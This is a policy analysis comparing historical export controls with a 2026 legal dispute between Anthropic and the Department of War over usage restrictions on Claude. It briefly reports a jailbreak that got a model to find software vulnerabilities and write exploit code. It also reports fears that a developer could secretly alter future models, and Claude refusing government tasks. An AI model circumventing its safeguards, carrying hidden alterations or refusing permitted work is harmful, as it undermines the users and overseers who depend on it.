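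RSA Data Security, a leading encryption company, moved some development overseas by setting up a subsidiary in Brisbane and hiring two Australians, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, who had written a free version of Netscape's security protocol. The Commerce Department approved the plan on condition that no American technology or staff went into the product, according to a newspaper report that Bellovin (1999) passed on to a mailing list in *RSA's Australian deal*. American Banker's *Australia Deal Sets Stage for RSA Encryption Parley* reported that the product was RSA's first to be available outside the United States with keys of any length. RSA's head, Jim Bidzos, told Tech Monitor that the company could not otherwise compete with foreign rivals such as Baltimore.

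Nobody knew how much business American companies lost because of the encryption export rules. The National Research Council could not estimate the affected market to within a factor of 100. Annual sales of dedicated security products were several hundred million dollars, but sales of products that might include encryption were many tens of billions. Lost sales were just as hard to count. If a foreign customer never invited an American company to bid, the company could not tell whether the export rules or its prices were to blame. A later projection of $35 billion to $95 billion in losses over five years, cited in *Doomed to Repeat History* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), also calls for caution.

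There is better evidence that foreign competitors existed. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) found 805 products from 35 countries, up from 656 eighteen months earlier. At least 167 used strong encryption. A lobby group opposed to the controls helped pay for the survey, and a count of products is weak evidence of sales. But at least one foreign company clearly benefited. The German firm Brokat had won half of the European internet banking market after offering banks stronger encryption than they could get in American browsers.

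The US government gave way on encryption export controls in stages. It moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996. In September 1998, two months after the Electronic Frontier Foundation broke a 56-bit key, it let companies export 56-bit products without a license or a key recovery plan. A year later it announced that it would lift nearly all limits on retail products, and it issued the new rules in January 2000. By then a majority of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to relax the controls, as Kehl and colleagues recount.

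Foreign competition strengthened the case for relaxing encryption controls, but the companies also had customers, such as banks and online shops, that needed strong encryption to do business. An AI developer that refuses to help with mass surveillance is mostly protecting people who are not its customers, so it can expect less commercial support.

The weak keys outlasted the rules. In 2015, researchers found that many websites and browsers still contained code for export-grade encryption, and that attackers could force them to use it. Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *A Messy State of the Union*, described the attack that became known as FREAK:

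1. A browser asks a website for an ordinary secure connection.
2. An attacker between them changes the request to ask for export-grade encryption.
3. The website replies with a weak 512-bit key.
4. Because of a bug, the browser accepts the weak key even though it never asked for one.
5. The attacker factors the key and can then read and alter the traffic.

By 2015, factoring an export-grade key took hours, and many servers reused the same key for days. More than a quarter of secure web servers still supported such keys.

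*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes the Logjam attack, which targeted a different method of agreeing on keys. Among the million most popular websites, it worked against 8.4 percent of those that offered secure connections. Most of the vulnerable sites relied on one of two standard 512-bit numbers. After a week of preparation for each number, the researchers could break a connection in about a minute.

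Kehl and colleagues, who were arguing against new limits on encryption, call the FREAK and Logjam attacks a direct result of splitting products into domestic and export grades. FREAK also needed a coding error and Logjam a flaw in the protocol, but neither attack would have been possible without the export-grade modes. AI developers that build a less restricted model for one government customer take a similar risk, because the model still exists after the dispute ends and someone may steal it or use it for another purpose.

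### Satellites on the munitions list

In October 1998, Congress transferred export licensing of commercial communications satellites from the Commerce Department to the State Department, effective March 1999. It acted after allegations that American manufacturers had helped China improve its rockets while investigating failed launches. The transfer put satellites under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the same rules that had covered encryption. A foreign buyer could need American approval to see technical data, choose a launch site or resell the satellite. A single controlled part could make a satellite subject to these requirements.

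American manufacturers lost market share, though the figures depend on how analysts define the market. The Space Review put the US share of commercial satellite manufacturing at 83 percent before the change and 50 percent afterwards. CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free* cites a study in which the share fell from 63 percent in 1996–98 to 41 percent in 2002–05. In both cases, American companies lost between a third and two-fifths of their earlier share.

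European manufacturers began selling "ITAR-free" satellites, built without controlled American parts, which customers could launch on China's cheap Long March rockets. An executive quoted in Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) complained that foreign manufacturers had this advantage and asked for "a level playing field". According to The Space Review, Chinese operators had bought no satellites subject to US export rules since the change and had turned to European suppliers instead. But avoiding American parts completely was difficult. In 2013 the American electronics maker Aeroflex agreed to pay $8 million over unlicensed exports, some of them for satellites that Thales Alenia Space had sold as ITAR-free, and Thales dropped the line.

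The rule's share of the American decline is disputed. Via Satellite (2000) reported that worldwide revenue from satellite manufacturing fell from $11.8 billion in 1998 to under $10 billion in 1999. A satellite takes years to build, so a rule that took effect in March 1999 can explain little of that drop. The magazine wrote that the controls were clearly hurting American companies, but that it might be impossible to say how much. CSIS's *Preserving America's Strength in Satellite Technology* (2008) points to other causes. The technology was spreading, and governments in Europe, Japan, China and India had decided to develop their own satellite industries, which would probably have taken some of the market anyway.

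The rule was aimed largely at China, and Chinese buyers stopped buying, which is the best evidence that it had a direct effect. Elsewhere, its main effect may have been to give customers already considering a European satellite another reason to choose one.

In a preliminary 2011 report, the State and Defense departments concluded that communications satellites could, under certain conditions, leave the munitions list without threatening national security, according to Via Satellite's *Recovering from ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011). Congress allowed the change in January 2013, and most communications satellites returned to the Commerce Department's control the following year, after fifteen years of lost sales. Washington kept the ban on exporting them to China, the restriction it cared about most.

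The manufacturers had not chosen these restrictions and lobbied to remove them, so the case is weak evidence of how long a company will defend a norm of its own. It does show that many buyers will pay to avoid products that require another party's permission, even if they have no plans that the other party would forbid. Switching satellite suppliers also takes years, while a customer whose software can run on several AI models may be able to switch in weeks.

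### Armed drones and the permissive supplier

The Missile Technology Control Regime is a voluntary arrangement, founded in 1987, to limit exports of missiles and other unmanned systems that could deliver weapons of mass destruction. Its strictest limits cover systems that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometers, and its 35 members are supposed to refuse nearly all exports of these systems. The rules treat large armed drones much like missiles, so drones such as the American MQ-9 Reaper fall into this category.

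The United States followed the rules closely. By June 2017 it had exported armed drones to only one country, according to Horowitz (2017). Inkstick's *Unmanned and Uncontrolled* later listed six buyers, all members of NATO.

Buyers of American drones also had to follow international law and additional American rules on how the drones were used, and Washington could withhold spare parts and ammunition if they did not. China set no such conditions, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2018). It was therefore a permissive supplier in the earlier model's sense, and it was willing to sell to countries that the United States had refused.

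China is not a member of the regime, although it says it follows the guidelines and that its export models fall just below the strictest category. It became a major exporter of armed drones after 2011. Inkstick counted 14 buyers, mainly in Central Asia, the Middle East and Africa, and Majalla's *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* notes that few of China's customers were democracies. Jordan bought Chinese CH-4 drones after Washington turned down its request for armed American ones, but by 2019 it was trying to sell the CH-4s, apparently because they were not as good as the American drones.

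*Proliferated Drones*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, argued that American restraint had not significantly slowed the spread of armed drones, because buyers could go to China or Israel. Horowitz counted about 17 countries with armed drones in 2017, six or seven of which had acquired them in the previous two years. He had co-written a CNAS report on the subject, so the two assessments are not independent. No one can observe how many countries would have had armed drones if the United States had been selling them too. But the restraint clearly kept American drones, and the conditions attached to them, out of many of the countries that bought Chinese ones.

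The United States has loosened its policy on armed drone exports several times. In 2015 the Obama administration set out terms for considering exports case by case. The Trump administration made sales easier in 2018, and in 2020 it reinterpreted the Missile Technology Control Regime so that slower drones no longer faced near-automatic refusal. In September 2025 the State Department confirmed that it would review requests for large drones as it does those for fighter aircraft, according to Army Recognition's *US drone policy reform confronts Chinese UAV influence and reinforces allied defense*.

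China's drone exports grew before these changes, which fits the idea that Chinese sales caused them. Supporters of looser rules also cited China. The Mitchell Institute (2021), which promotes American airpower, wrote that attempts to adjust the regime "may have emboldened China" to seek influence through drones. One of the first large sales Washington proposed after the 2020 change was to the United Arab Emirates, which already had Chinese drones.

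But other explanations fit too. American drone makers had lobbied for looser rules for years, as an opinion piece critical of the change noted (Common Dreams, 2020). The administration that took office in 2017 wanted to increase arms exports generally. The proposed sale to the Emirates, which later stalled, followed their agreement to normalize relations with Israel. There was also a reasonable technical argument that a drone which flies for hours and returns to base is more like an aircraft than a missile. CNAS (2017) had recommended treating drones more like traditional aircraft for that reason.

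Israel was already a major drone exporter outside the regime, so American companies would have faced competition even without China.

Chinese sales probably contributed to the loosening, mainly because refusing a sale looked pointless when the buyer could get a similar weapon the following year. The sales alone are unlikely to have been enough, since years passed between China's first exports and the largest American changes. The evidence would be stronger if internal records showed officials deciding on particular sales because a buyer had threatened to go to China.

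Washington did not match China's terms, either. CNAS recommended selling to close partners that accepted principles for proper use, and American law still let the government set conditions on how buyers used the drones. Competition therefore weakened the limits on who could buy drones much more than the limits on how they could be used. The same may be true for AI developers, but only if their model is good enough that a buyer will accept conditions to get it.

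The comparison is limited because the drone makers wanted to sell and their government held them back, whereas in the Anthropic dispute the company wanted the restriction and the government wanted it removed. The drone case is therefore evidence of how competition weakens a government's restraint. A company with investors to satisfy could well give in sooner than a government would.

### How nuclear suppliers agreed on limits

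The most sensitive nuclear technologies are enrichment, which concentrates uranium, and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel, because both can produce the material for a weapon. A reactor alone does not give a country a bomb, but in the 1970s suppliers began offering enrichment and reprocessing technology to win reactor contracts.

Brazil's 1975 agreement with West Germany was the largest of these deals. The American company Westinghouse had built Brazil's first power reactor, but Brazil came to see the United States as an unreliable fuel supplier after Washington changed its supply policy in 1974. Brazil wanted to enrich uranium itself, according to the Wilson Center. West Germany offered enrichment and reprocessing technology and up to eight reactors. France had agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. An exporter that refused to include sensitive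 technology could lose the whole contract.

In May 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The US secretary of state, Henry Kissinger, then approved secret talks among the main suppliers. He did not want the United States to act alone and "go charging around the World, like Don Quixote", a phrase quoted in the Wilson Center's *The Making of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 1974-1976*. If American companies gave up sensitive exports while French and German companies continued, the technology would still spread and the Americans would lose reactor sales.

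The group began with seven members: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. France had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a group limited to the treaty's members would have left out one of the most important sellers. The members agreed on a list of goods that would require international safeguards and on conditions for supplying them. They also promised restraint in exporting sensitive technology but did not ban such exports. They published the guidelines in 1978.

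The main suppliers did change their behavior. France announced in December 1976 that it would sign no new contracts to export reprocessing plants, and West Germany followed in June 1977. South Korea, one of the cases in Miller's study, had already given up its planned French plant under American pressure, and France withdrew from the Pakistani project in 1978. West Germany went ahead with its agreement with Brazil, but Brazil completed only one of the planned reactors.

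Agreement was easier because there were few nuclear suppliers, and all the major ones, including the Soviet Union, took part in the talks. Despite their other disagreements, none of them wanted more countries to have nuclear weapons. The restriction was also narrow. Companies had to give up only the sensitive extras and could keep selling reactors, the profitable part of the business. If every supplier withheld the extras, none would lose a reactor contract by refusing to provide them.

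The members could check on each other fairly well, because a reprocessing plant is large, takes years to build and needs parts from many companies. They could also make their own companies comply by denying export licenses. AI developers have no equivalent power over one another, and antitrust law makes it risky for them even to promise joint restraint.

The agreement also depended on American power. West Germany and South Korea relied on the United States for their defense, and Washington pressed both over the sensitive deals. The guidelines alone might not have been enough. Some of the planned plants might also have failed anyway, since nuclear projects often ran out of money or political support.

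The system had serious gaps. Pakistan built an enrichment program with centrifuge designs A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands and parts from European companies. In 2008 the group, by then much larger, exempted India from one of its main conditions at the request of the United States. The shared rules were strongest when the powerful members wanted to keep them, and those members could make exceptions when their interests changed.

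### When restraint held

Four well-known cases are too few to prove a general rule, but drones and nuclear technology are useful to compare because in both, a government that refused to sell risked losing customers to one that would. Only the nuclear suppliers brought their main competitors into an agreement. Lawfare's *Preventing the Proliferation of Armed Drones* explained that changing the Missile Technology Control Regime, which covers drone exports, required the consent of every member, including Russia, and that China and Israel were outside it.

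An agreement also needs to leave its members something to sell. The nuclear guidelines did, but the missile regime blocked almost all sales of large armed drones, so companies had much more to gain from getting around it. The satellite rule had a similar problem until the US government narrowed it. A restriction on a few uses of an AI model should cost the developer little revenue, because it can still sell the model for everything else. The restriction becomes expensive when the government makes the rest of the developer's business depend on dropping it.

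The time competitors need to catch up also matters. Programmers in other countries could write strong encryption from published methods, and they had hundreds of products on the market while the American limits were still in force. European companies needed years to offer satellites without American parts, and most countries could not build an enrichment plant without help. An AI developer's lead may last only months. If so, a restriction that depends on one company's lead is closer to the encryption case.

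Finally, suppliers are more likely to keep to a common limit when they would all be exposed to the harm from breaking it. The United States and the Soviet Union both had reason to fear new nuclear powers, whereas a country that sold armed drones could usually expect any misuse to happen somewhere else. A limit on helping people make biological weapons is closer to the nuclear case, since an attack could reach any supplier's country. Suppliers have less to fear from dropping a ban on domestic surveillance, as with drones, because the harm falls mainly on the people being watched.

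## The court record of the Anthropic dispute: pressure to drop restrictions

Anthropic refused to give up two usage restrictions in its dispute with the Department of War, one of which was a ban on domestic surveillance. Companies and governments usually settle such disagreements in private, but Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, 2026. The resulting court record includes emails, draft contracts, sworn statements and two conflicting rulings.

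### From negotiation to ultimatum

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In fall 2025 the Defense Department discussed putting it on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to replace every usage restriction with an "all lawful uses" term, according to the August judgment of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It seems to have given up the others in ordinary bargaining, before any official threatened it with anything worse than losing the sale.

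Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, negotiated for the department, exchanging emails and draft contract language with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier if it could not accept the two limits.

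On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum on "any lawful use" terms that made the department's negotiating position a general policy. After that, an exception for Anthropic would have meant departing from a published rule.

The two sides also argued in public. Amodei published an essay in January calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and discussed the subject with the New York Times in February. Hegseth said the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

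Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, met Hegseth on February 24. By Heck's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He did not describe Claude as unsafe or insecure. But he said other vendors had never raised such concerns, and he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions.

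Venable pointed out that these threats contradicted each other. A designation treats a company as too dangerous to buy from, while an order under the Defense Production Act treats its product as essential. But the threats reinforced each other as bargaining pressure. Anthropic could not count on being able to walk away from the contract, because the government might force it to keep supplying Claude, and it could not count on keeping its other business if it stayed out.

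Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. He gave agencies such as the department six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if Anthropic was unhelpful in the meantime. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He added that no company doing business with the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

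Neither man cited a legal authority, as the lawyers Mortlock, Mosman and Levine (2026) noted in *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"*, an alert to government contractors.

### Pentagon work, federal work and everyone else's business

The February announcements included three measures that differed greatly in reach: excluding Anthropic from Pentagon work, banning it across the federal government, and ordering military contractors to stop dealing with it.

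The department made the Pentagon exclusion official within days. On March 4 Anthropic received formal notices under two statutes. The department's chief information officer then told its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all their systems within 180 days, and applied the ban to contractors' work for the department.

Civilian agencies began carrying out the federal ban within hours. The General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's purchasing, suspended access to Anthropic's models. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude, and a State Department message told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP". The National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders. The agency that regulates housing finance also announced that it was dropping Anthropic's products.

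The order to contractors was the broadest, because it covered private business with no connection to the military. The government's lawyers later conceded that this secondary boycott had no basis in statute. They asked Judge Rita Lin to assume that Hegseth could not have meant what he wrote.

They also described a much narrower policy in court, according to a legal update on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles. They said contractors could keep using Claude in work for commercial customers and other federal agencies. A contractor could even use Claude under a general license to write software for one of the department's national security systems, unless the department separately told it not to.

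But Hegseth never withdrew the order. At a hearing in March, the government's lawyers declined to accept an injunction against it and said the department "will take action as needed". Judge Lin pointed out that the department has broad freedom to choose its contractors, so it could enforce the boycott by quietly not renewing contracts. A contractor that earned far more from the military than it saved by using Claude had good reason to follow Hegseth's words rather than the lawyers' interpretation of them. The Turkish banks that stopped all their Russian transactions had reasoned similarly.

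### The losses Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's own executives estimated that the company could lose billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. They also told the court that the full set of measures would reduce revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by 50 to 100 percent. More than 100 enterprise customers had contacted Anthropic to express fear or confusion about dealing with it, and investors had raised similar concerns.

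One Anthropic partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model to serve the Food and Drug Administration. That agency has nothing to do with weapons, so Anthropic lost this business because of the wider ban or caution about it.

To get an injunction, Anthropic had to show harm that money could not repair, which gave it a strong reason to emphasize the worst outcomes. Its range of 50 to 100 percent also suggests that it didn't know how many clients would leave, and clients who made worried inquiries had not necessarily canceled their contracts. But the government offered no competing estimate. Trade associations representing contractors independently reported terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, though they also supported Anthropic in court.

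More importantly, the measures did not last long enough to test the estimates. On March 26, Judge Lin suspended all three in an *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, less than a month after Trump and Hegseth announced them. The government later cited Anthropic's growing revenue as evidence that it had suffered no harm, but Judge Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after the injunction. Nobody knows how many customers would have left if the boycott had continued for a year.

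Anthropic also refused before it knew whether a court would help. Its executives may have valued the two restrictions more than everything they expected to lose, or they may have expected to win quickly. We can't tell which from the later injunction, but it made refusing much less damaging than it had looked on February 26.

### Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic

Section 3252 is one of the two statutes behind the exclusion. According to an analysis in Lawfare, Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to get into the Pentagon's classified networks. Before excluding a supplier under the statute, the secretary must conclude in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

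The government's entire rationale for the designation was in a four-page memorandum that Michael dated March 2, one business day after Hegseth announced the decision. The department's rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but this one came from Michael, who was negotiating Anthropic's contract.

Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not reach, alter or shut off a model once the department had deployed it. The government did not dispute this. Its lawyers then argued that the danger lay in future versions, which Anthropic might "poison" before delivery. They also conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque, so the remaining difference between Anthropic and its rivals was that the department did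 not trust Anthropic.

On August 27 Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic, holding that the statute covers only covert acts. Hegseth had declared that less intrusive measures were unavailable, but she found no sign that anyone had considered any. One obvious measure was to end the contract, and Anthropic had offered to help do that.

Judge Lin also ruled that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. Michael had written that the risk grew partly because the company was behaving "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had accused it of arrogance and "corporate virtue-signaling". The department had worked with Anthropic under the same restrictions for about two years and raised no supply chain concern until the argument became public.

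She found that the government also committed a violation by failing to give Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before the measures took effect. She relied on the D.C. Circuit's recent Hesai decision. The government had shown no urgent reason to skip this step, and a short exchange could have corrected Michael's mistake about how deployed models work.

Judge Lin rejected one of Anthropic's claims, that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers simply by directing agencies to stop using the company's products. But she set aside the designation and the boycott and barred the agencies involved from carrying them out. She left the department free to choose another supplier by lawful means.

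### Constitutional limits on indirect pressure

The boycott threatened companies that did business with Anthropic to change Anthropic's conduct. The Supreme Court considered this kind of pressure in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). After a school shooting, Maria Vullo, head of New York's financial regulator, urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with the gun-rights group. The group alleged that she also offered an insurer leniency on unrelated violations if it stopped serving gun organizations.

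The Court ruled unanimously that, if the allegations were true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticize a group's views and try to persuade others to avoid it, but they may not threaten its business partners to punish or suppress its speech. Judge Lin cited the decision in rejecting the government's argument that a dispute over business terms involved no protected speech.

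This protection is limited because *Vullo* concerned punishment for speech. A company that refuses a contract term without speaking publicly would find a retaliation claim much harder to prove. The government told Judge Lin that it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. She found that it had not proved this, largely because of what officials had said and when. A future administration could avoid much of this problem by keeping its complaints about a company out of the documents.

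An earlier case in 2026 supports this concern. Government employees' unions challenged an executive order, and the federal appeals court that covers California upheld it. The talking points issued with the order contained hostile remarks, but the order itself had no retaliatory language, and the court thought the government would have issued it anyway. Judge Lin found the Anthropic dispute different because Trump and Hegseth had put hostile language in the directives themselves.

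Companies that work for the government also have somewhat weaker speech protection than other speakers. When a government ends a contract because of what a contractor said, courts weigh the contractor's speech against the government's interest in running its operations. Judge Lin held that this balancing test did not apply to an exercise of sovereign power, and added that Anthropic would have won under it too. But a department that only ended its own contract would have a better chance of winning.

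*The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) proposes a First Amendment defense of Anthropic's refusal itself. In *303 Creative LLC v. Elenis* (2023), the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a web designer to create wedding websites expressing a message she opposed. The paper argues that the Pentagon's demand would similarly have forced Anthropic to create new Claude models that would assist with surveillance and autonomous weapons.

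This argument fits trained refusals better than the restrictions in dispute, which were purely contractual, so Anthropic could have deleted them without any training. The argument would matter much more if the government used the Defense Production Act to demand a model with different values. Courts would then have to decide whether training a model is a form of expression, which *303 Creative* does not settle.

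### The Pentagon's case

A military that builds one company's model into its intelligence and planning cannot easily replace it in the middle of a war. Even Trump's order allowed six months for the change. As long as the military uses the model, it depends on a supplier whose leaders may disagree with how it fights.

Ending Anthropic's access to the deployed model does not remove this dependence, because the department also needs new versions, and Anthropic gives each one what Amodei has described as an identity, character and values of its own. According to Fortune (2026), government lawyers argued at the July hearing that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot fully evaluate them. Because of this opacity, they feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model.

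Michael said that in a meeting on December 4, 2025, Anthropic's leaders told him the department could call the company in real time to request an exception to a contract limit. They apparently meant to offer flexibility, but to a commander it could mean waiting for a software company's permission during an attack.

Michael also reported that an Anthropic executive had questioned another of the department's suppliers about the use of Claude during a military operation. Amodei later confirmed that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Still, the department had some reason to wonder what would happen if the company did object to a use.

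Another argument appeals to democracy, since elected officials answer to voters for how the military uses force and Anthropic's executives do not. Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a crucial supplier reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon at the D.C. Circuit. In an April post reported in Fox News's *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, acting attorney general Todd Blanche also insisted that the military needed full access to the models it relied on.

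Some people who distrust the Pentagon's plans share the worry. A commentary in Tech Policy Press called Anthropic's limits a form of "reverse regulation", in which a private company sets rules for public institutions. The author accepted that such terms are legal and common but thought that public law should settle basic questions of privacy and national security. Amodei argued that the law had not yet caught up. Both see a gap in the law, but they disagree about whether a supplier should fill it in the meantime.

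These arguments give the department a strong reason to choose a different supplier. They are a weaker reason to exclude Anthropic from civilian agencies, and hardly any reason to tell a defense contractor to stop using Claude in unrelated business. Some of them also apply to every AI supplier, because a rival that signs an "all lawful uses" term still trains models whose behavior the department cannot fully predict.

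### The D.C. Circuit's ruling for the Pentagon

Anthropic had to challenge the other exclusion separately, because Congress sends disputes under Section 4713, part of the 2018 supply chain act, directly to the D.C. Circuit. On April 8 three judges refused to suspend that exclusion during the case, so it stayed in force even while Judge Lin's injunction suspended the other measures. The three judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in wartime purchasing (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*).

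At the May hearing, two of the judges seemed to doubt they could second-guess Hegseth. Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson sharply criticized Hegseth's decision.

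They divided the same way on September 25, when the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion. Part of the disagreement with Judge Lin comes from the wording of the two statutes:

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that party might do | Sabotage, malicious additions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious additions, data extraction, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
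| What the rule protects | National security systems | Information technology more generally |
| Notice to the supplier | No standard advance notice | Advance notice, unless urgent security needs justify a delay |
| Where the supplier can sue | District court | D.C. Circuit only |
| Result for Anthropic | Won on August 27 | Lost on September 25 |

Much depends on how broadly "manipulate" is read. On its own, the word can describe almost any deliberate control over how a product works, including training a model to refuse certain tasks. The majority took this broader view, though the word might cover only hostile acts when read alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce".

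In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticized the judges for relying on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. But "any person" is broader than "an adversary", so the two statutes would still differ even if "manipulate" were read narrowly.

The majority also judged the facts differently from Judge Lin. Katsas stressed that Anthropic trains limits into Claude and that these had stopped it from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". Judge Lin considered the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention an ordinary technical problem that the company had fixed. Katsas treated such refusals, and the disagreement over the military operation, as reasons to doubt that Claude would work when the department needed it.

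On free speech, the majority held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. This nearly contradicts Judge Lin, but the D.C. Circuit ruled only on the department's exclusion, while she was also considering the president's ban and Hegseth's boycott, where the hostile language was most obvious.

The majority also found that the department had informed Anthropic promptly and then given it a fair chance to object. Anthropic (2026) said in its brief that it received a notice on March 4 but did not get the determination behind it until March 19, ten days after it had sued. The department did not decide the company's request for reconsideration until early June, according to the D.C. Circuit docket.

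Henderson dissented. She did not think Anthropic met the definition of a supply chain risk, and she thought the majority's reading meant that enforcing a contract could count against a supplier. That would affect restrictions much less controversial than Anthropic's. For example, a cloud company that forbids customers to attack other networks also reserves the right to stop a use that a military might consider lawful.

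After the two rulings, the department can still keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, which is the narrowest of the government's measures. Judge Lin's ruling against the federal ban and the boycott concerned different actions, and the D.C. Circuit left it in place.

### Whether accepting the terms would have helped

In 2026 the government's lawyers told Judge Lin that the department feared hidden changes to Claude "regardless of" its contractual rights. She took this as a concession that Anthropic could not have avoided the measures by accepting the "all lawful uses" term on February 27. On that view, the threat lacked the assurance Schelling thought coercion needed, that complying would avert the punishment.

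The finding probably reflects the government's legal argument more than what would have happened in February. Hegseth had presented acceptance as the way to avoid the designation. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement. Judge Lin herself thought the government might well have made a quiet deal after punishing Anthropic in public. If Anthropic had signed on time, the department would most likely have kept using Claude.

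But Anthropic would have had little protection afterwards. If officials could treat a lack of trust as a supply chain risk, they could make the same threat over the next disagreement, or over a trained refusal they believed the company had hidden.

### Continued interest in Mythos

The government kept seeking Anthropic's help while it defended the exclusion. On April 17, ten days after Anthropic announced its plan to use Mythos for cyber defense, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on the model. Judge Lin cited news reports that the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos and that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying it.

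The National Security Agency is part of the Department of War. Judge Lin thought such cooperation was hard to reconcile with a real fear that Anthropic would sabotage its models, and the government gave her no explanation.

The department could want Mythos for cyber defense and still refuse to depend on Claude in combat, because cyber defense involves neither of the two disputed uses. Officials in different parts of the government may also have disagreed. Either way, the interest in Mythos fits the earlier argument about quality leads, since a supplier with a model that officials badly want can keep some government business even after rejecting the government's terms. It is unclear whether a supplier could do so without that lead, particularly as OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic.

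### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider the September decision. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without requiring evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The company also argued that the department had skipped the advance notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicted with Judge Lin's. More broadly, it warned that US companies could be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

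As of November 20, when Morse (2026) published *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse thought it probably would, because the court had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are little evidence for a prediction, and the court could rehear the case without reversing the panel's decision.

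After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. The ruling covers only work for the department. Hegseth had no legal power to order contractors to drop the products from their other work, so any that do will be acting voluntarily.

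## Pressure to add restrictions: orders, market bans and purchasing conditions

In June 2026, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its newest models because officials thought the models' safeguards were too weak. At the time, the Department of War was still defending its exclusion of the company for keeping two usage restrictions. Other governments have blocked chatbots until the developer changed them, or made a model's behavior a condition of sale.

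### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

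On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including American customers. The cutoff also gave allied governments a reason to look for alternatives. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) notes that the government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

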